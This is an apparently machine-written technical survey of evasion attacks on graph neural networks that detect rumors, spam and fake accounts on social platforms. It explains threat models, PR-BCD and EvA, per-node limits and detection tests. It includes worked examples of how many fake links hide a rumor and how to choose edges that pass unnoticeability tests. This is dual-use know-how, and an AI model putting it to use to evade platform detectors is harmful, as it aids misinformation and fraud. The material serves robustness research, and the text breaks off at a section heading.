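# Evasion attacks on graph neural networks in social networks: what attackers can see, which edges they can change, and which nodes they target

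## How the attack problem is defined on a social network

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges between some of them. It labels a node using the node's own features and those of its neighbors, the nodes it shares an edge with. Social media data can be represented as a graph in which accounts, posts and comments are nodes, and posting, reposting and replying create edges. Researchers have trained GNNs on such graphs to find rumors, spam and automated accounts.

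Using the neighbors makes these classifiers more accurate, but it also lets a person change a post's label without editing the post, by changing what links to it. In an evasion attack, someone adds or removes a few edges after training, while the classifier's parameters stay fixed, so that the classifier mislabels chosen nodes. Research on the problem began to grow quickly in 2018. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) gave the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change how a model classifies another account that the fraudster does not control. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) described a risk in credit scoring, where a criminal could look trustworthy by connecting to the right people on Facebook or LinkedIn.

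Many attacks have appeared since, and their success rates are hard to compare. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reran seven attacks and eight defenses in more than 453,000 experiments and found that the choice of target nodes and how the attacked model was trained could completely distort the results. So a success rate means little unless we know what the attacker could see and change, and which nodes' misclassification counted as damage.

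### The social graph

*Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) builds its graph from users, messages and comments, with three types of edge. A user-message edge joins a user to a message they posted or reposted. A message-comment edge joins a comment to the message it answers. A user-user edge joins a user to the author of a message they reposted, or joins two users who reposted the same message. It does not record follows or friendships. The graph has no edges between a user and a comment, between two messages, or between two comments.

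*Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks on Social Media* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same three types and infers the user-user edges in the same way, because its data contains few follow relationships. Its larger graph, from the Chinese platform Weibo, has 10,280 nodes: 3,387 messages (1,538 of them rumors), 2,440 users and 4,453 comments. It has only 16,412 edges, so each node has a little over three on average. Nearly all of the graph's roughly 52.8 million pairs of nodes are unlinked, so an attacker who may add edges has far more options than one who may only remove them.

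In this construction, a repost creates more than one edge. If Bea reposts Al's message, the graph gains a user-message edge from Bea to the message and a user-user edge from Bea to Al. Both papers formally define an attack as if each edge could be changed independently.

### How a GNN labels a message

*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which is still a common model to attack. Each node starts with a vector of numbers that describes it. If the node is a message, the vector might encode its text. In each layer, every node takes a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbors' vectors, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The final layer turns each node's vector into a probability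 for each label.

The weight on a neighbor in that sum is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of links the two nodes have, including one link from each node to itself. A neighbor with more links therefore gets a smaller weight. If $d_i = 4$, a neighbor with $d_j = 4$ gets a weight of 1/4, and a neighbor with $d_j = 100$ gets 1/20.

Each layer carries information one step along the edges, so a two-layer GCN labels a message using the nodes within two steps of it. These nodes make up the message's receptive field. Edits outside the receptive field don't affect the label, so *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a waste of budget.

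A GCN treats all edges alike, which is a poor fit for a graph where one edge means "posted this" and another means "replied to this". The relational GCN (R-GCN) gives each relation type its own weights. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, designed it for knowledge graphs (databases of facts about entities). Their rule for one layer is easiest to follow in two steps. First, node $i$ gets a summary of its neighbors for each relation type $r$:

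$$s_{i,r} = \frac{1}{c_{i,r}} \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} W_r h_j$$

Then the layer combines the summaries with the node's own vector:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big( W_0 h_i + \sum_r s_{i,r} \Big)$$

The terms are as follows:

- $h_j$ is the vector of neighbor $j$ as it enters the layer, and $h_i^{\text{new}}$ is the vector of node $i$ as it leaves.
- $W_r$ is the learned weight matrix for relation type $r$, and every layer has its own. Because a poster and a comment go through different matrices, they can push a message's label in different directions even if their vectors are identical.
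- $N_r(i)$ is the set of neighbors that node $i$ has under relation $r$, and $c_{i,r}$ is a normalizing constant. The usual choice is the number of those neighbors, which turns the summary into an average.
- The sum in the second step runs over the relation types and adds these averages together.
- $W_0 h_i$ is the node's own vector with its own weights, so that a message's content still counts after it has absorbed its surroundings.
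- $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, again usually ReLU.

Lyu and colleagues' rumor detector applies this rule to the three social relation types, with the neighbor count as the constant. Its last layer outputs a probability that each message is a rumor.

An R-GCN averages neighbors separately within each relation type. If a message has two posters and 200 comments, one new repost makes up a third of the user average, however many comments there are. In a plain GCN, the comments go into the same sum as the posters and reduce the new repost's weight. A message's protection against fake reposts in an R-GCN therefore depends on how many user links it has. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suspected that the fixed constant hurt accuracy around nodes with very many links, and suggested learning weights for individual neighbors instead.

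### Changing the graph before or after training

In a poisoning attack, unlike an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, and the classifier learns from the altered version. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li et al., 2020) covers both attacks with one formula, in which $G$ is the clean graph, $\hat{G}$ is the altered graph and $G'$ is the training graph. In both cases, the attacker wants bad predictions on $\hat{G}$. The attack is evasion if $G' = G$ and poisoning if $G' = \hat{G}$. Poisoning is usually harder to compute because each candidate edit also changes the classifier's parameters, so the attacker has to anticipate the retraining.

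The same edit can do different damage in evasion and poisoning. Ngo and colleagues allowed one change per target and measured how often a GCN mislabeled targets that it had previously labeled correctly. With Nettack, the algorithm from Zügner and colleagues' 2018 paper, the rate on the Cora citation network was 29.6% for evasion and 33.5% for poisoning. On the Citeseer network it was 28.1% and 36.4%. Part of that gap may come from retraining, because Ngo and colleagues deliberately included targets that the classifier had only narrowly labeled correctly, and a retrained classifier can mislabel some of those even without an attack.

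The problem definition also specifies whether the test nodes are present during training. In transductive testing, the classifier is trained and tested on the same graph, with the test nodes' labels hidden during training. In inductive testing, the test nodes arrive after training, as when a platform uses an existing model to classify new posts.

Lyu and colleagues' 2024 definition, like much of the literature, combines transductive testing with evasion. Zügner and colleagues called this combination unrealistic because if the test nodes take part in training, the model should be retrained on the altered graph, and the attack becomes poisoning. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that an edit at test time makes the setting inductive, strictly speaking, with the edit as the only change to the graph. They also show that this setup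 can make a defense look stronger than it is, since a model that has memorized the clean graph can ignore the edit. The setup is still usable for comparing attackers on a fixed classifier, but it is weaker evidence about how a platform would fare with new posts.

### What the attacker sees, edits and aims at

The 2024 definition by Lyu and colleagues uses a graph $G = (V, E)$, a trained node classifier $g$, and three sets.

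The observable set $V' \subset V$ contains the nodes that the attacker can see. The editable edges $E'$ are the node pairs whose link the attacker may add or remove:

$$E' = \{(v_i, v_j) \mid v_i \in V',\ v_j \in V',\ \psi((v_i, v_j)) \in \mathcal{L}\}$$

Here $\psi$ gives the relation type of a pair and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of the three types. So both ends must lie in $V'$, and the pair must be of a kind that the social graph allows. The target set $O \subset V$ contains the nodes that the attacker wants misclassified. The attacker turns $G$ into a changed graph $\tilde{G}$ so as to maximize the attack loss

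$$L_A = \sum_{v_i \in O} L(g(v_i), y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the true label of node $v_i$, $g(v_i)$ is the classifier's output on the changed graph, and $L$ measures how far apart they are.

The usual change is an edge flip, which adds a missing link or removes an existing one. Attack models also need a budget, a cap on the number or total cost of the changes, because otherwise the attacker could rewire everything in $E'$. Lyu and colleagues set the budget in their experiments as a number of steps. Zügner and colleagues include it in the definition as a limit $\Delta$ on the total number of changed edges and features, and also require the altered graph to keep roughly the same distribution of links per node. A budget alone gives only limited protection against detection. Dai and colleagues point out that adding many friends in a short time looks suspicious, as does befriending someone with no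 friends in common, so they allow only edits between nodes that are already within a few steps of each other.

One attack can produce a higher total loss over the targets than another while causing fewer mistakes. Suppose $O$ contains three rumors that the classifier scores at 0.8 each, anything above 0.5 counts as a rumor, and $L$ is cross-entropy, which for a rumor is minus the natural logarithm of its score. An attack that lowers one rumor's score to 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged gives a total loss of about 5.05. An attack that lowers all three scores to 0.4 gives a total loss of only about 2.75, even though it hides three rumors instead of one. Two papers can therefore use the same $V'$, $E'$ and $O$ and still rank the same attacks differently if one sums the loss and the other counts mistakes.

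An attack is targeted if $O$ is one rumor, or the few that a spreader cares about, and global if $O$ is all of $V$. A global attack aims to lower accuracy everywhere, but in practice an attacker with a small $V'$ can only affect the nodes within reach of the editable edges. The terms in the sum for all other nodes are constant, so maximizing over all of $V$ gives the same answer as maximizing over the nodes within reach. This is why "global" sometimes means every node in the graph and sometimes every node the attacker can affect.

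Papers define "targeted" and "untargeted" attacks differently. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses "targeted" only for attacks on a single node, while Jin and colleagues use it for attacks on any set of nodes smaller than the whole graph and call an attack on the whole graph "untargeted". *Blackknife* (2026) uses "untargeted" in another sense, for an attack on one chosen node that succeeds if the node gets any wrong label. This second sense makes no distinction when the only labels are rumor and not rumor, because each node has only one possible wrong label.

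The definition does not require the targets to be in $V'$. A direct attack changes the target's own links, while an indirect attack changes other links in the target's neighborhood and relies on the classifier to pass the effect on to the target. Under the 2024 definition, a target outside $V'$ can only be attacked indirectly, because the attacker can change an edge only if both its ends are in $V'$. Zügner and colleagues classify attacks by which nodes the attacker controls, and call an attack an "influencer attack" when the target is not one of those nodes.

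### Counting the editable edges

A small example shows how much these sets restrict an attacker. A graph with 10 users, 12 messages and 8 comments has 30 nodes, which form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Of these, 261 have an allowed type: 120 user-message pairs, 45 user-user pairs and 96 message-comment pairs.

Now suppose $V'$ contains 3 users and 4 messages. These seven nodes form 21 pairs, but the six message-message pairs can't be edited because they have no relation type. That leaves 15 editable pairs: 12 user-message and 3 user-user. In 2022, Lyu and colleagues used a narrower rule that only allows new user-message links. If 4 of the 12 already exist, the attacker can add 8. With a budget of three edits, an attacker who could edit any of the 435 pairs would have about 13.6 million combinations to choose from, compared with 455 for 15 pairs and 56 for 8.

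The definition uses a single set, $V'$, for both what the attacker can see and what the attacker can edit, so it cannot describe an attacker who sees much of the network but controls little of it, which is probably the usual case. The natural reading is that $V'$ contains the attacker's own accounts and posts. This sets reasonable limits on editing but is too strict about what the attacker can see, because anyone can collect posts, reposts and replies on a public platform. An attacker with three accounts may well be able to see all 30 nodes. If $V'$ instead includes everything the attacker can see, $E'$ grows to all 261 pairs, which lets the attacker create and delete links between strangers.

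Zügner and colleagues had kept the two separate. Their default attacker knows the full data and controls a set of attacker nodes, and can change an edge if at least one of its ends is in that set. This is closer to how reposting works, because a user needs an account but does not need control of the message. In the small graph of 30 nodes, with the relation types kept and the three users as the controlled nodes, the attacker can edit 60 pairs: 36 user-message pairs (three users times twelve messages) and 24 user-user pairs. If the attacker also controls four messages, but both ends of an edge must be controlled, the total falls to 15.

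The one-end rule also has a flaw, at least for removals. It would let an attacker delete a stranger's repost of a message the attacker controls, because that message is one end of the link. Few platforms allow this without deleting the message itself. Rules that only allow new links avoid the problem.

Seeing more of the graph would help an attacker even if the allowed edits stayed the same. How well a controlled user can hide a rumor depends on the classifier's score for that user, which depends on neighbors that may lie outside $V'$.

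### Knowing the graph and knowing the model

The standard labels for an attacker's knowledge describe how much the attacker knows about the classifier. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the parameters, and can compute how each edge affects the loss. A grey-box attacker knows part of it. Typically this attacker has the training data and labels but not the parameters, and uses the data and labels to train a surrogate model in place of the real classifier. The attacker then designs edits against the surrogate and hopes they also work on the real classifier. A black-box attacker knows at most the classifier's outputs.

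The term "black-box" is used for attackers with different levels of access to the classifier. Dai and colleagues distinguish three settings: the attacker sees the classifier's confidence, sees only the predicted label, or can query the classifier only on some examples and must attack others. They call the last the restricted black-box setting. *PEANUT* (2026) also describes its attacker as "restricted black-box", but that attacker can read the raw output scores for the nodes under attack, which is one of the less restrictive settings in Dai and colleagues' scheme. In *Blackknife*, the attacker gets no outputs while preparing the attack and submits only the finished edits to the classifier.

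Black-box attackers can differ greatly in how much of the graph they see, which would put them in very different positions on a social platform. Jin and colleagues' attacker has no access to the model's parameters or training labels, but can read the complete list of edges and every node's features. The *Blackknife* attacker sees a target, the nodes directly linked to it and the edges between them, plus the features of the nodes available for editing and the target's true label.

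Knowledge of the model also cannot replace knowledge of the graph, or vice versa. An attacker who has leaked parameters but sees only half of a message's neighborhood cannot compute the message's exact score, because the model's sum includes the other half. An attacker who sees the whole graph but has no access to the model can train a surrogate if labels are available, but may still misjudge which edits matter. The 2024 definition specifies the attacker's view of the graph through $V'$ and leaves knowledge of the model open, so it covers both white-box and black-box attackers.

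### How many links it takes to hide a rumor

A deliberately simple classifier shows the effect of these limits. Every node has a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The classifier replaces a message's score with the unweighted average of that score and its neighbors' scores, then labels the message a rumor if the result is above 0.5. Real GNNs average whole vectors and apply learned weights, so the numbers are only illustrative.

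A rumor scores 0.8 and has two neighbors, users at 0.9 and 0.7. The average is 0.8. The attacker now links it to trustworthy-looking users who score 0.1:

| Added links | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | rumor |
| 1 | 0.625 | rumor |
| 2 | 0.52 | rumor |
| 3 | 0.45 | not rumor |

Three links are enough here, but a rumor with 20 neighbors, all scored 0.8 like itself, needs 16. Its 21 scores add up to 16.8, so after $k$ new links to neighbors scored 0.1, the average is $(16.8 + 0.1k)/(21 + k)$. Fifteen links leave the average at 0.508, and the sixteenth brings it below 0.5, to 0.497. Ngo and colleagues also find that nodes with many links resist attack better in trained GNNs. They warn that the usual way of picking targets underrepresents such nodes and so makes attacks look stronger.

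Now suppose that $V'$ contains the two-neighbor rumor and only one user at 0.1. The attacker can link that user to the rumor only once, because an edge either exists or does not. This lowers the average to 0.625, and a larger budget cannot lower it further. Adding users at 0.6 to $V'$ does not help either, because linking them to the rumor only moves the average toward 0.6, which is not below the threshold. Removing edges could help. If the rumor's two existing neighbors are also in $V'$, the attacker can cut both links and add the user at 0.1, for an average of 0.45. That takes three edits, the same as before, but one of the links probably belongs to the rumor's author, and cutting it would mean taking the post down.

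Three links may also be too few, because influence runs both ways along an edge and the number needed depends on the new users' other neighbors. Suppose the classifier averages twice, as a two-layer GNN roughly does, and the new users have no other links. In the first round, the link to the rumor raises each new user's score from 0.1 to 0.45, so the new users lower the rumor's score less in the second round. The attacker now needs eight of them. If each new user instead has nine other neighbors at 0.1, the first round raises its score only to about 0.16, and two links are enough.

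Averaging twice also makes indirect attacks possible. An attacker can leave the rumor's own links alone and connect its neighbor at 0.9 to a user at 0.1. If that neighbor's only other link is to the rumor, its score after the first round is 0.6 instead of 0.85, and the rumor ends at about 0.72. One direct link from the rumor to the same user, again with no other links, would bring the rumor to about 0.67. The indirect edit is weaker here, but it works on a rumor whose own links the attacker cannot change.

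## Attacks on all nodes at once: PR-BCD and EvA

When the target set $O$ contains every test node, the attacker has to divide one budget among thousands of nodes, and many of them are poor value. A node that the classifier already mislabels needs no edits, and a node with many links may use up edits that could have flipped several others. The attacker wants to maximize the number of mistakes:

$$\sum_{v_i \in O} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

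Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the label the classifier gives node $v_i$ on the changed graph, and the bracket is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. This sum is a step function. With two labels, lowering a node's score for its true label from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the sum unchanged, while lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 adds one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to choose which edge to try next.

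The usual solution is to maximize a smoother loss instead. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) also estimate how many edge changes each node can provably withstand, and give more weight in that loss to nodes that can withstand few. Most of the budget then goes to the nodes whose predictions are easiest to change.

### Choosing a loss

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy, a natural choice because classifiers train on it, can waste most of the budget. Suppose the attacker can make only one of three edits, each of which lowers one node's score for its true label. The table shows how much each edit adds to three losses.

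| Node | Score before and after | New mistake? | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mislabeled | 0.05 → 0.01 | no | 1.61 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Near the boundary | 0.55 → 0.45 | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.396 |
| Confidently correct | 0.99 → 0.95 | no | 0.04 | 1.65 | 0.005 |

Cross-entropy favors the already mislabeled node by a factor of eight. The Carlini-Wagner loss, which researchers borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, ignores mislabeled nodes but favors the confident one, where the edit doesn't cause a mistake either. Only the tanh margin favors the edit that causes a mistake. It subtracts the classifier's raw score for the true label from its raw score for the highest-scoring wrong label, then applies the tanh function, which is steep around zero and flat far from it.

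Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, proposed the tanh margin after seeing this waste in some of their attacks, where cross-entropy kept rising while accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its original level. On Cora ML, a citation network of about 2,800 papers, a GCN had 82.7% accuracy before any attack. With a budget of 10% of the edges, the same attack algorithm reduced accuracy to 72.0% using cross-entropy and 66.2% using the tanh margin. When they applied the edits to a GNN with their own defense, however, cross-entropy did slightly more damage, leaving 74.5% accuracy compared with 75.8% for the tanh margin.

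### PR-BCD: gradients on a random sample of edges

Gradient attacks also needed a lot of memory. An older method, projected gradient descent (PGD), keeps a variable for every pair of nodes. On PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, such an attack needs around 20 GB. On a product network with 2.4 million nodes, the full table of pairs alone would take 24 TB.

Geisler and colleagues solved this with Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), which looks at only a small random block of pairs at a time. It works as follows:

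1. Draw a block of node pairs at random and give each a variable $p$, starting at zero. This is the probability of flipping that pair's edge.
2. Run the classifier on a graph with fractional edges. A missing edge with $p = 0.3$ counts as an edge of weight 0.3, and an existing edge with $p = 0.3$ keeps a weight of 0.7. Compute the gradient of the loss for each $p$ and take a step that increases the loss.
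3. Project the variables back onto the budget, so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most $\Delta$.
4. Keep the promising pairs and replace the others with new random ones. Then return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining variables with smaller steps.
6. Turn the probabilities into real edge flips by random sampling.

The projection subtracts the same amount from every variable and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the budget is two edges and a gradient step leaves the block's four variables at 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Subtracting 0.2 and clipping gives 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which sum to 2. PR-BCD normally replaces only the pairs at zero, but it always replaces at least half the block, so here it also replaces the pair at 0.3.

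*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) points out that the projection enforces the budget only on average. If the budget were two edges and the attack ended with the probabilities 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, a random draw would flip all three edges 21% of the time. PR-BCD therefore makes several draws, rejects any that exceed the budget, and returns the most damaging of the rest.

The subtraction also explains why an attacker can't ignore nodes the model already mislabels. Geisler and colleagues tried a cross-entropy loss that counts only correctly labeled nodes. It worked well for a greedy attack, which never undoes an edit, but hardly helped PGD. Once a node flips, its edges get no more gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting from them, so the node flips back after a few rounds. The tanh margin avoids this because it keeps pushing a newly flipped node until it is well past the boundary.

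Sampling node pairs at random did little to weaken the attack. On Cora ML with a 10% budget, PR-BCD reduced the GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for PGD. On a citation network with about 170,000 nodes, training the classifier and attacking it took less than two minutes in total. On the product network, changing roughly 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, which is about what a model gets if it ignores the links. The Weibo graph of Lyu and colleagues has about 52.8 million node pairs, so a typical block of 500,000 would cover about 1% of them at a time.

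PR-BCD became a standard baseline, and one later method learns from recorded PR-BCD attacks. PR-BCD is a white-box attack that assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge of the graph, the model and the labels, and it needs a model with usable gradients.

### EvA: search without gradients

Akhondzadeh and colleagues presented EvA (Evolutionary Attack) at the ICLR conference in 2026. They argue that gradients are a poor guide to edge flips because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight, but an attacker can only add or remove the whole edge. They argue that gradients also measure each edge's effect separately. On CoraML, they found pairs of edges where either flip alone lowers the loss but both together raise it.

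EvA uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate attacks and repeatedly combines the best ones. It numbers all the node pairs, and each candidate lists the pairs to flip, with as many entries as the budget allows. The 30-node example from earlier has 435 pairs, so a candidate with a budget of three could be [12, 208, 391].

A candidate's fitness is the classifier's accuracy on the changed graph, and lower is better. To choose a parent, EvA draws two candidates at random and takes the one with lower accuracy. It then makes a child by joining parts of two parents' lists. For example, [12, 208, 391] and [77, 140, 5] could produce [12, 208, 5]. Mutation then replaces a small share of the entries at random, 1% in most of the experiments. Each replacement must touch at least one target node that the classifier still labels correctly, because further edits to a mislabeled node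 gain nothing.

Dai and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm as a simple baseline in 2018, and gradient attacks soon overtook it. Most of EvA's improvement comes from the fitness function. On CoraML with a 10% budget, a basic genetic search lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.1% to 76.9%. Adding only the new mutation rule lowered it to 68.8%, changing only the fitness function to accuracy lowered it to 48.3%, and making both changes lowered it to 42.0%.

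EvA needs little memory because it stores only one number per edge in the budget for each candidate. Its main drawback is the number of queries. With 1,024 candidates and 500 rounds, it has the classifier label about half a million altered graphs. Joining many of these into one large graph saves time but doesn't reduce the number that the classifier must label. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many queries can be unrealistic. EvA is a black-box attack because it needs only predicted labels from the classifier, but it also needs the whole graph and the targets' true labels to compute accuracy. An attacker without a private copy of the classifier would have great difficulty running it.

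### How much accuracy each attack removes

The table shows accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean more damage. The budget is a percentage of the edges that touch the attacked nodes. The CoraML, Citeseer and PubMed results are for a GCN.

| Dataset | Budget | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| CoraML | 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| CoraML | 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
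| CoraML | 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% |
| Citeseer | 2% | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Citeseer | 10% | 74.3% | 58.3% |
| PubMed | 10% | 55.5% | 42.9% |
| PubMed | 15% | 49.3% | 40.5% |
| Amazon-Computers | 1% | 77.3% | 72.9% |
| Amazon-Computers | 10% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.1% | 69.8% | 69.2% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 1% | 66.3% | 66.9% |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report an additional drop of about 11% on average, but the gap depends heavily on the dataset and budget. On CoraML it is under 2 points with a 1% budget and over 16 points with a 10% budget. On Amazon-Computers, a network of products that people buy together, it shrinks as the budget grows. On ogbn-arxiv, the largest graph in the table, PR-BCD does slightly better with a 1% budget.

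EvA does much better on that large graph if it splits the target nodes into groups and attacks them one group at a time. This lowers accuracy at 1% to 61.1%. Splitting also makes PR-BCD stronger, though still weaker than EvA, so some of the gain on large graphs comes from splitting rather than evolution. EvA also benefits more than PR-BCD from extra computing power. On PubMed, EvA's results improved with larger populations and more rounds, while PR-BCD barely improved as its blocks grew from 500 pairs to 4 million.

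When EvA attacks a single node, it uses the tanh margin as its fitness function instead of accuracy. Accuracy is 1 until the attack succeeds and then 0, so it can't rank the failed candidates. On CoraML, PR-BCD did better when it could change only one edge, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten changes per target, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. This pattern fits the argument about gradients, since a single edit can't interact with any others. In one-edit tests by Ngo and colleagues, which did not include EvA, PR-BCD had the highest evasion rate against a GCN on both Cora (32.1%) and Citeseer (34.5%).

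Because EvA needs only a number to rank its candidates, it can also attack things other than accuracy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used it to reduce the number of nodes with a robustness certificate, a guarantee that a node's label will stay the same under a limited number of edge changes. The model's accuracy stayed the same, so a defender who checked only accuracy on some labeled nodes would miss the attack.

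### Why transductive tests mislead

These results come from inductive tests. In a transductive test, the classifier has already seen the test nodes during training, and Gosch and colleagues prove that a defender can then reach perfect robustness without learning anything useful. The defender stores the clean training graph and runs the classifier on that copy instead of the altered graph. The predictions don't change, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy, whatever the attacker's budget. This fails for new nodes because the stored graph doesn't contain them.

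Real defenses can come close to this trick by accident. Earlier work reported that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked graphs, made GNNs more robust. Those experiments also used self-training, in which a first model labels all the unlabeled nodes and a second model trains on those labels. In a transductive test, the unlabeled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model has already been trained on predictions for them from the clean graph. When Gosch and colleagues separated the two techniques, self-training accounted for most of the robustness, and adversarial training alone could even make a model less robust. When they combined both with a more flexible GNN, its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks because it had memorized which label went with which node's features.

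Transductive tests can also hide differences between attacks. With a 15% budget on CoraML, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that three attacks, including PR-BCD and EvA, reduced a GCN's accuracy to between 58.7% and 60.8% in a transductive test. In the inductive test, PR-BCD reduced it to 52.7% and EvA to 37.7%. Transductive tests are still common; the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, for example, uses one.

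### Limits on changes per node

A budget for the whole graph can be large compared with any one node's neighborhood. On Cora-ML, 5% of the edges is 798 changes, while most nodes have fewer than three edges. Gosch and colleagues found that when PR-BCD flipped a node's prediction, it had often added more edges to that node than the node originally had. It is then unclear whether the original label is still correct. For example, if someone replaces all of a paper's citations, the paper may belong to a different field, judging by the graph alone.

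Their attack, LR-BCD, also limits how many links can change at each node, usually to half the node's number of links, rounded down. It changes the projection step of PR-BCD to go through the candidate edges from the highest value to the lowest and accept an edge only if the total budget and the budgets of both its ends have room. Under the usual limit, a node with one link can't gain or lose any. The two-neighbor rumor in the earlier toy example, which needed three new links to pass as genuine, could gain only one.

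Per-node limits matter most when the total budget is large. On Cora-ML, a GCN's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 57.4% under PR-BCD and 59.2% under LR-BCD with a 10% budget, and to 38.0% and 48.5%, respectively, with a 25% budget. The limits also affect adversarial training. A model trained against PR-BCD on a small social network learned to ignore the links almost entirely, which made it robust but defeated the purpose of using a GNN. When training included per-node limits, the model still used the links.

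EvA loses much of its advantage under such limits. On CoraML with a 10% budget, EvA reduced a GCN's accuracy to 42.0% without the limits, but a version that stays within them reduced it only to 56.1%, compared with 64.4% for LR-BCD. On PubMed with a 15% budget, LR-BCD reduced the GCN's accuracy to 56.8% and the limited version of EvA reduced it to 61.0%, although Akhondzadeh and colleagues write that EvA is consistently better than LR-BCD.

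### Detecting the changes

Many papers claim that their attacks are unnoticeable because the altered graph passes a statistical test. The test compares a property of the graph before and after the attack, such as the distribution of links per node, how often a node's neighbors link to each other, or how similar linked nodes are. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined four such tests in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* and found them easy to evade.

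They first used PGD to generate four times as many candidate edges as the budget allowed, then picked, one by one, those that changed the measure least. This reduced the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, while weakening the attack's effect on accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The measures also missed small attacks. Scores stayed near zero until the added edges reached about 5% to 12% of the graph's original edge count, and none of the four measures reached statistical significance when fewer than 10% were added. Most of the budgets in the table above are no larger than that, so passing one of these tests is weak evidence that an attack would go unnoticed.

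Jo and colleagues propose scoring individual edges instead. Their model, LEO, uses the attacked graph's structure and node features to learn which edges look out of place. One of their six datasets is a social network of 7,624 LastFM users with 27,806 friendships. For PGD attacks on this network, LEO had a 0.853 probability of ranking a random fake edge as more suspicious than a random real one. A simpler model based only on how similar linked users are did better, at 0.896. Jo and colleagues did not test PR-BCD or EvA, though PR-BCD is closely related to PGD.

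A ranking this good would still leave a platform with many false alarms. An attack that adds 2% more edges to the LastFM graph creates about 556 fake friendships. If a detector caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones, it would flag about 445 fake friendships and 2,781 real ones. But a platform also knows when each link appeared and which account created it. None of these measures uses that information, so they may underestimate what a platform could detect.

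### The worst case and real attackers

No one on a social platform can change the edges between arbitrary pairs of strangers, but Geisler and colleagues justify studying such attacks by arguing that a defender needs to know the worst case. Suppose one attacker can edit any edge, and a weaker attacker has the same targets and budget but can edit fewer edges. The stronger attacker can make every attack the weaker one can, so the weaker attacker can't do more damage. A classifier that withstands the stronger attacker's best attack will therefore also withstand the weaker attacker's.

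The argument is valid for the best possible attack, but neither PR-BCD nor EvA is guaranteed to find that attack. When PR-BCD reduces a GCN's accuracy to 58.5%, the worst case is 58.5% or lower. EvA reduced it to 42.0% on the same dataset with the same budget. A defender who had treated the PR-BCD result as a floor would have set it at least 16.5 points too high, and a weaker attacker with a better search method might have pushed accuracy below it. Certificates do guarantee a floor, but Geisler and colleagues warn that even the efficient ones may be too slow for large graphs. The bound also covers only edge changes between existing nodes, so it does not apply to someone who registers new accounts.

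A defender who prepares for the wrong worst case can also choose the wrong model. On Citeseer with a 25% budget, Gosch and colleagues compared two versions of the same GNN, one trained against PR-BCD and one against LR-BCD. The version trained against PR-BCD did 3.4 points better under PR-BCD but 1.6 points worse under LR-BCD. If real attackers can change only a few links per account, the version trained against LR-BCD is the better choice, even though it does worse against the stronger attack.

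In one experiment with EvA, Akhondzadeh and colleagues modeled a more realistic attacker, who buys 1,000 accounts on a social network and uses them to affect how a classifier labels other users. They simulated this on ogbn-arxiv with 1,000 random control nodes and 1,500 random targets. With a 1% budget, EvA lowered accuracy on the targets to 59.3% and PR-BCD to 64.9%. With a 5% budget, the results were 53.9% and 54.7%. A global attack can therefore still do harm when the attacker controls only 1,000 accounts, although this attacker could see the entire graph.

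## Fake accounts that know only part of the social graph

PR-BCD and EvA need the whole graph, but someone who runs fake accounts on a social network can usually crawl only part of it. In *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, Wang and Gong (2019) studied such an attacker, who wants the platform to classify a chosen group of fraudulent accounts as normal. They report that knowing 20% of the graph is enough for the attack to work. They designed the attack against a detector that is not a GNN, then tested whether the same edits also fool GNNs.

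### How reputation scores spread

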